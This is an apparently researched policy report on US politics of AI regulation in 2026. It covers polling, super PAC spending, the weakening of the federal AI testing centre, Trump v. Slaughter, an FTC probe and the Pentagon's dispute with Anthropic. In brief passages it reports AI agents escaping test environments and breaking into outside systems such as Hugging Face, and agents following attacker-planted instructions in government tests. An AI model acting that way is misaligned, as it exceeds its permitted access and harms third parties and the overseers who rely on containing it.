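| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, June–July | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Rutgers | 5,154 adults, July–August | AI should face strict regulation because of its risks, rather than minimal regulation to promote innovation | 62% | 57% |
| Navigator Research | National survey, October | There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |
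| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, October | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves | 82% | 61% |

The gap between the parties ranges from 5 points to 22, and wording probably explains much of the variation. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, which invites Democrats to rate Trump poorly. The Georgia poll contrasted government with companies, which divides the parties on most subjects. Rutgers mentioned neither, but it recruited people online by quota rather than at random, so its figures are less dependable. None of these questions described a particular law or what it would cost.

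Supporters of both parties also agree on the main aim, which is to keep AI under human control. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it very or extremely important for the government to do this, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). On other aims, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

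*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports experiments in which people moved their positions towards those that researchers attributed to Trump. Republicans who cared about an issue were less willing to follow him when his position ran against the usual party line, but more willing when it matched. Opposition to regulation is a traditional Republican position, so these results suggest that Republicans who care about AI should have been easy for Trump to persuade. Yet the share of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little rose from 53% in February and March 2026 to 58% in June and July. With about 500 Republicans in each survey, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the share fell.

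Publicity about donors and lobbyists may be part of the reason. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three experiments that party endorsements persuaded supporters much less once they learnt that lobbyists or donors were behind the party's position. Technology companies' donations to Trump and his allies were heavily publicised in 2026, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation on AI.

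However, partisanship has affected how people feel about AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. This reversal may have little to do with AI itself, as people seem to feel better about many things when their party holds the White House. CCCR (2026), a survey from the University of Wisconsin, found a similar reversal in how Democrats and Republicans judged their own families' finances after Trump replaced Biden.

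Partisan divisions over AI and over its regulation need not occur together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican and Democratic local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about regulating it. The Rutgers respondents, by contrast, disagree about AI but largely agree about regulating it. Officials and the public are different groups, so the contrast doesn't show a trend, but it gives some reason to doubt that partisan feelings about AI must turn into partisan policy.

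That could change if voters came to associate the issue with one party. In April, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly split over which party would handle AI better, with 51% choosing Democrats and 46% Republicans. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats, although the Associated Press poll in October found that few people saw an advantage for either party. Republicans who now want regulation might become less supportive if they came to see it as a Democratic cause.

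### Distrust of experts and the example of Covid

Covid vaccination suggests how harmful it can be when trust in experts divides along party lines. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter files. They used deaths from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, age group and county would have died each week without the pandemic, and counted any deaths above that number as excess.

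In the first year of the pandemic, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. From April 2021, when every adult could get a vaccine, to the end of that year, deaths were 25.8% higher than expected among Republicans and 18.1% higher among Democrats. After adjustment for age and state, the gap was 7.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 9.3. It was wider in counties with lower vaccination rates.

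The timing points to vaccines, but the study can't prove it because Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone had died of. The gap appeared mainly in Ohio, and in Florida it was not statistically significant over the pandemic as a whole. Its size also depends on the method, since an earlier version of the study put it at 10.4 points. Party may partly reflect other differences in health. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* found that ideology had become a better predictor of health during the 2010s, before Covid.

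Vaccines are an imperfect comparison for AI because people who distrusted vaccine experts could refuse the vaccine, but nobody can opt out of frontier AI in this way. Most of the added risk of refusing fell on the person who refused, whereas distrust of AI experts would do harm through votes and laws, and that harm would fall on everyone. Public health officials also largely agreed that the vaccines worked, and trials supported them, while AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and have no comparable trials to settle the question.

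Warnings about AI have so far come from more than one political camp, and some come from the heads of the companies that build it. Navigator Research found that the public would most trust independent experts, outside government and industry, to regulate AI. But this trust might not last. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Anthropic denied this. People who share his suspicion may also distrust any researcher with ties to the company.

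The Covid case does seem relevant in two ways. Republicans and Democrats died at similar rates until a vaccine was available, and agreement on AI regulation in general may likewise not last once a president of one party signs the first federal law. Leaders also can't always undo a division once it exists. Trump's administration had funded the vaccines, but some of his supporters booed when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021.

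### Campaign money and divisions inside the parties

The most expensive fight over AI in the 2026 elections was in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Two networks of super PACs, which are funds that may spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter ones. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act and was running in a district so safely Democratic that the primary would in effect decide who won the seat.

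Bores lost, although his side spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending for him at $15 million and Leading the Future's spending against him at $8 million. Over the whole campaign, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates had safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

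*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) identifies that state's Senate race as the largest of these contests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group with close links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, and that she lost a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans lost ground almost everywhere that day, so her defeat is weak evidence about AI. However, more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

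The money could make AI more partisan. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in each case mainly to Republicans. Many Democrats campaigned against the technology companies. But both AI networks supported candidates from each party, and those candidates did not always agree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

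Republicans were already divided over AI regulation. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis also opposed Trump's attempts to preempt state AI laws, though his own AI bill failed. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, as saying that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation.

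Democrats disagree at least as widely. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Common Dreams reports that others on the left think superintelligence is a distraction from what governments and companies can already do with AI.

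In Utah, the obstacle to the bill was its sponsor's own party in Washington. In New York, a Democrat's AI law made him a target in a Democratic primary. Conflicts within parties will matter in the new Senate, where even a united Democratic majority would need four Republican votes to pass an AI law.

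## What happens to AI oversight when the executive faces fewer checks?

Since Congress has passed almost no law on frontier AI, federal oversight falls to bodies inside the executive branch. A president who faces few checks can replace the people who run those bodies, redirect their work or keep their findings secret. The same president could also use this control to speed up their work and increase their funding. The Trump administration gained more of this control in 2025 and 2026 and now has a short record of using it.

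### What an overseer needs

Some AI failures are visible only to specialists with good access. For example, an AI agent may book the right flight but do something harmful in the process. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI testing, points out that testers who check only the booking will miss this. To see every step, they need the company's records, and to prevent harm, they need the model before its release. They must then be free to report bad news. Someone must also be able to act on the report, and must treat the government's friends and critics alike.

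Executive aggrandisement could damage AI oversight even if every order is lawful. Suppose government testers find that a new model can help people attack power grids, and that its maker is a large donor to the president. The head of the testing body has a reason to delay the report if the president can dismiss her at will. If he dismisses her anyway and picks a successor for loyalty, the successor may never order such a test again. The best specialists can earn far more in industry, so they leave. The government publishes a rival company's failures but not the donor's, and the rival concludes that the president's goodwill matters more than the tests. It may then share only what the law requires, which is very little at the federal level, or try to win the same goodwill.

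Outsiders would notice a dismissal, but they might never learn of a delayed report or a missing test. That makes the less visible damage hard to prove or rule out.

### The AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign rivals' systems.

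CAISI continued to do useful testing. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were 12 times as likely as the American agents it tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. That finding suited the administration, but CAISI also found security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI then fixed. The new name and mission therefore look like the kind of change in priorities that any new government may make.

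The centre fared worse in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, July 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. By November it still had no permanent head, and according to the Associated Press it had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

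Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had described a plan in October to move three senior officials there. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money from the arrangement.

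The vacancies and the silence have damaged the centre's expertise and its reporting of bad news, but their cause is less clear. The critics describe what the White House might do to a finding, but none claims it has done so. Funding does not explain the change well, since the centre receives $10 million a year, about what Congress gave it under Biden. A lack of legal independence does not explain it well either, because neither the AI Safety Institute nor CAISI was ever legally independent. The British equivalent, which has about eight times the budget, is also part of a government department and publishes regularly. Such a body can evidently do good work when ministers want it to, but it has little protection if they lose interest.

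### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often tried to provide that protection by limiting the president's power to dismiss an agency's leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was the model. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

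In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the legal grounds for removal. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. This tested agreement with policy rather than personal loyalty, but it removed the only commissioners likely to object to what the others did. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts adopted the core of the unitary executive theory and held that the president must be able to dismiss officials who use executive power on his behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

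The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among them. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack.

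Congress therefore probably cannot create an AI regulator that makes binding rules, brings cases and has leaders the president cannot dismiss. The Congressional Research Service lists some substitutes. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the other party must agree. The Senate could refuse to confirm nominees. These measures can stop an agency from doing something harmful, but they cannot make it investigate a company the president wants to protect.

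The opinion may leave room for a body that only investigates and informs. Roberts contrasted such work, which can assist Congress, with the power to sue companies, and wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. A testing body of that kind could perhaps publish unwelcome findings without fear of the president, but it would still depend on officials he controls to act on them.

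It is also unclear whether the ruling covers lower-level employees. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told ABA Journal that its wording was broad enough to give the president direct control of nearly all federal employees, though older precedents protect them. No court has yet read it that way, but if courts did, a specialist at CAISI could lose her job over a test result.

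### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside computer systems. The investigation appears to count against the fear that a commission under presidential control will leave powerful companies alone. Unlike CAISSI, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, and its investigations can end in penalties.

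The inquiry may have modest aims. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that a senior FTC official said America must win the race to superintelligence and that the commission was not telling companies to stop. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said earlier that month that existing laws were more than sufficient for AI. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the commission had not said at the start of October whether it had found any violation.

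Nothing made public at that point showed selective enforcement. The obvious check is to compare how the FTC treats Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, with how it treats xAI, whose owner helped pay for Trump's campaign. But a spokesperson declined to give details of the inquiry. Before 2025, a Democratic commissioner would have seen the files and could have published a dissent if the demands were lopsided. By the time of the Slaughter ruling, the commission had only two members, both Republicans.

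*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a research group that tests AI models and has investigated safety incidents for the companies. The commission may just want METR's evidence, but an outside evaluator that expects the government to demand its records might write less down, and a company might share less information with it.

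### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the commitments voluntary, and when reporters asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

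Voluntary promises aren't in themselves a sign of backsliding. Biden also relied on them in 2023, and Trump's reason for avoiding stricter rules is that a slowdown could help China. But the accord might be easier to enforce than it looks. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and doesn't arrange one may be deceiving consumers, which the FTC can punish. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss would decide whether to bring such a case. Every company that signed therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the White House, whether or not anyone there intends to use this power.

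Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), their first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. They will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The White House said in November that Trump had formally established the force, so there is little to judge yet beyond its membership.

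Clayton has no background in technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). But he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and brought cases against cryptocurrency firms, so he is more than a loyalist. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and Pentagon officials in charge treats AI safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Secrecy is justified for some results, such as instructions for making a weapon, but classification would also let officials hide a finding because it embarrassed them or a company they favoured.

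### The case for presidential control

The administration and other supporters of the Slaughter ruling argue that presidential control makes agencies answerable to voters. In Roberts's words, people then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." Caruso (2026), writing for a libertarian law firm in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that officials with protected posts could set policy and prosecute people without any meaningful check. Roberts also doubted that such officials were ever above politics. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenting justices, which argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's hold on it. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, points out that either party can use the power. A president who wanted strict AI rules could replace an unwilling commission on the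 first day in office.

Sotomayor replied that the old system already gave presidents a good deal of influence. They chose the chair and shaped the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed with each administration. The law prevented complete control, which a president could use to turn an agency against his enemies and do favours for his friends. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared part of this worry. He wrote that presidents now control the rule-making and judicial powers Congress gave these agencies, and that those powers should return to Congress and the courts.

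The accountability argument for presidential control of AI testing is serious, but it assumes that voters can find out what their government has done. They can't blame a president for ignoring a dangerous test result if nobody publishes it. The case for presidential control is therefore much stronger if the testers must publish their results, but CAISI has stopped publishing.

A single executive may also act faster. Alexander Hamilton defended a one-person presidency in 1788 partly for its "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and a commission that must assemble and vote would struggle to respond to AI agents attacking hospitals overnight. So far, though, the response to real incidents has not been quick. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trump created the force in October, and its report will arrive nearly seven months after the attack.

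Testing and emergency powers also need not belong to the same body. Clayton has compared AI with aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and safety together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Congress gradually separated those tasks. In 1974 it moved crash investigators out of the transport department so that they could criticise it freely. In 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, it removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation regulator's duties. The regulator, whose head answers to the transport secretary, can still ground an aircraft type within hours.

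One argument for letting presidents dismiss members of independent commissions is that companies can capture those commissions. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. The Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission, let no new airline join the major national carriers between 1938 and 1978. Companies could capture an AI commission too, because most people who understand frontier AI work for a few companies or hope to.

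Companies can influence a president too, and may find one person easier to persuade than five. David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's first AI adviser and still advises him, as does Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Kupor came from the investment firm of Marc Andreessen, who helps to fund the campaign for light federal rules. Their presence makes it difficult to argue that presidential control keeps out industry influence, though they may give good advice, and some know the industry far better than most officials do.

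### Deregulation or backsliding?

A government that repeals a rule because it thinks the rule does more harm than good is deregulating, even if it is mistaken. A government is backsliding when it weakens the people or institutions able to check the executive. A practical test is whether others could still discover and correct a mistake. Deregulation can do more damage to AI safety than backsliding does, but the distinction matters because voters can reverse a bad rule more easily than they can restore a check they needed to find out that the rule was bad.

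The FTC's decision to cancel its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, was deregulation. In 2024 the commission accused the company of letting users generate false customer reviews, and barred it from offering such a service. In July 2025 Trump's AI plan called for a review of past FTC orders that burdened innovation, and that December the commission cancelled the Rytr order. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had voted against the case in 2024, before Trump gave him that role, so he was acting on an opinion he already held. The decision was public, and a later commission can bring similar cases.

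The dismissal of the Democratic commissioners is different, because it removed people who could have objected from inside the FTC. The Supreme Court has now approved it, and those who accept Roberts's reasoning will see it as correcting a constitutional error. But a lawful act can still count as backsliding, and this one removed a check. Its effect on AI safety has been small so far, since the agency still opened its investigation after the dismissals.

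It is harder to tell whether CAISSI stopped publishing because of backsliding or neglect, since either could deprive Congress and the public of information. The Democrats who take over congressional committees in January 2027 could find out more by demanding any unpublished reports. If CAISSI then resumes publishing, weak congressional oversight was probably part of the problem. If there are no unpublished reports, the centre may have lacked the staff to write them.

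Selective enforcement would do the most harm, because companies that feared it would have reason to hide their failures from the government. Neither the FTC's investigation nor the accord has provided an example yet. The closest case is the Pentagon's action against Anthropic earlier in 2026.

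## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the military use its AI for every lawful purpose. The administration said it could not trust such a supplier, and Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its opinions. Two federal courts have since disagreed about which side was right.

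### From contract to ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

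In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar term in all its AI contracts. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

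The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The disagreement still mattered because a contract would have bound the department even if its policy changed, and the Pentagon objected to a company having that kind of power over it.

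On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump announced the government-wide ban, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase Claude out. He accused a "radical left, woke company" of trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

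### What the laws allow

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Trump used it in 2020 to get ventilators made, and Biden used it in 2023 to require safety reports from AI developers. It's unclear whether the act can force a company to supply a product on terms the company has never offered, or to retrain a model so that it refuses less. The administration never carried out its threat to use the act against Anthropic, so no court had to decide.

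A supply-chain designation does the opposite and keeps a supplier out. Hegseth made two on 3 March under different laws. The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems if an "adversary" might sabotage those systems. Congress passed it out of fear that foreign suppliers would hide malicious code in military equipment. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar dangers but refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

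| | Older procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that reviewed its use | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

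Neither law let Hegseth forbid military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and the government later conceded that he had no such authority.

Lin also found it inconsistent to threaten to treat a company as essential to national security and then to label it a danger. The two positions may be compatible, though, since a government might reasonably worry most about a supplier it depends on and doesn't trust. An email from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, is harder to explain. He told Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after writing the memo that called the company an unacceptable threat.

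### The rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the ban and the older-law designation on 26 March, and in August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Michael's four-page memo was the government's entire written rationale, and it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown. The government argued that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and given the company a top-secret clearance during that time.

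Lin also rejected the government's technical arguments. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

The D.C. Circuit considered only the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation under that Act while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war. In September the court upheld the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion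 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority required only a reasonable judgement from Hegseth, not malice on Anthropic's part, and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority also held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act did require malicious intent.

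The majority relied partly on two incidents that Lin had discounted. In one, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Steptoe, the majority treated this as a claim that the operation would break Anthropic's terms. Lin, however, had found that the company took no action and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

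The majority argued that because developers train models to refuse some requests, a model might refuse a lawful order in battle without anyone at the company intervening. This is a better technical argument than Michael's first one, but it applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 Act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

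On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). There was no news of a decision by early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated work with military contractors.

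### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military acts within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision away from them.
3. Soldiers could die if an AI system refuses to work during an operation.
4. The Pentagon should therefore insist on all lawful uses and exclude suppliers that refuse.

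The democratic part of this argument is strong. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company with different values could use the same freedom to stop the military from doing something most voters want. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that companies may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on that supplier.

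However, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and secret operations may never reach a court. The government's argument is therefore weaker when Congress and the courts are not checking the executive. A military that needs a dependable tool has good reason to buy another one, but this doesn't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude.

Anthropic's argument can be set out in the same way:

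1. The law doesn't yet deal with what AI makes possible.
2. The developer understands best where its model is likely to fail.
3. A supplier may decline work, and the customer may go elsewhere.
4. A company may therefore sell its AI with limits and explain them in public without being punished.

Surveillance is the best example of the law lagging behind AI. American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Until recently they needed people to analyse it, which limited how many Americans they could follow. An AI system could combine the same data into a profile of almost everyone, and each purchase might still be legal. The usual remedy for an outdated law, though, is for Congress to change it, and a company that fills the gap itself is accountable to its owners rather than to voters.

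The claim that AI models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is persuasive for now, but it will weaken if models improve. Anthropic would then have to defend its limit on autonomous weapons on moral grounds alone, and it had already told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The Defense Production Act also limits a company's freedom to decline work. That freedom is easiest to defend when the customer has alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have held a veto over the military.

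Some critics accept neither side's argument. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who supported Anthropic in court, argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. This would give the limits democratic authority and apply them to every supplier, but Congress has been slow to pass any AI law. Opponents of military AI think Anthropic conceded too much. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and according to second-hand reports, the military used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*) and in the war with Iran (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

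### What rival companies accepted

Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses before Trump announced the ban. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. It also accepted all lawful uses, but said its contract excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. These exclusions relied largely on references to existing law and policy. OpenAI also said its own technical safeguards would apply, but Amodei told his staff these were "safety theater". Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clearer ban on intentional surveillance of Americans.

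If the limits in OpenAI's contract have real force, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which would suggest that politics or personal hostility played a part. If Amodei was right that the limits lack real force, the Pentagon was treating different terms differently, which is easier to defend. OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders could not determine which was true.

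Hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting its two limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. Employees of both companies also filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists other supporters, including 149 former judges, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians and the trade group CCIA. The only outside brief it lists for the government before the May hearing was Thayer's.

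### Did the courts work as a check?

A court blocked the government's widest measures against Anthropic. Judge Lin suspended the government-wide ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government obeyed without seeking an emergency stay. The company survived, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record, according to Adevărul. This doesn't show that the ban was harmless, because by then the injunction had been in place for almost eight months. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

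Courts were a weaker check on the Pentagon itself. American judges have long deferred to the executive on national security, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling is not by itself a sign of backsliding. But many of the most dangerous uses of AI would be military or secret, and courts are least likely to overrule the government on those uses.

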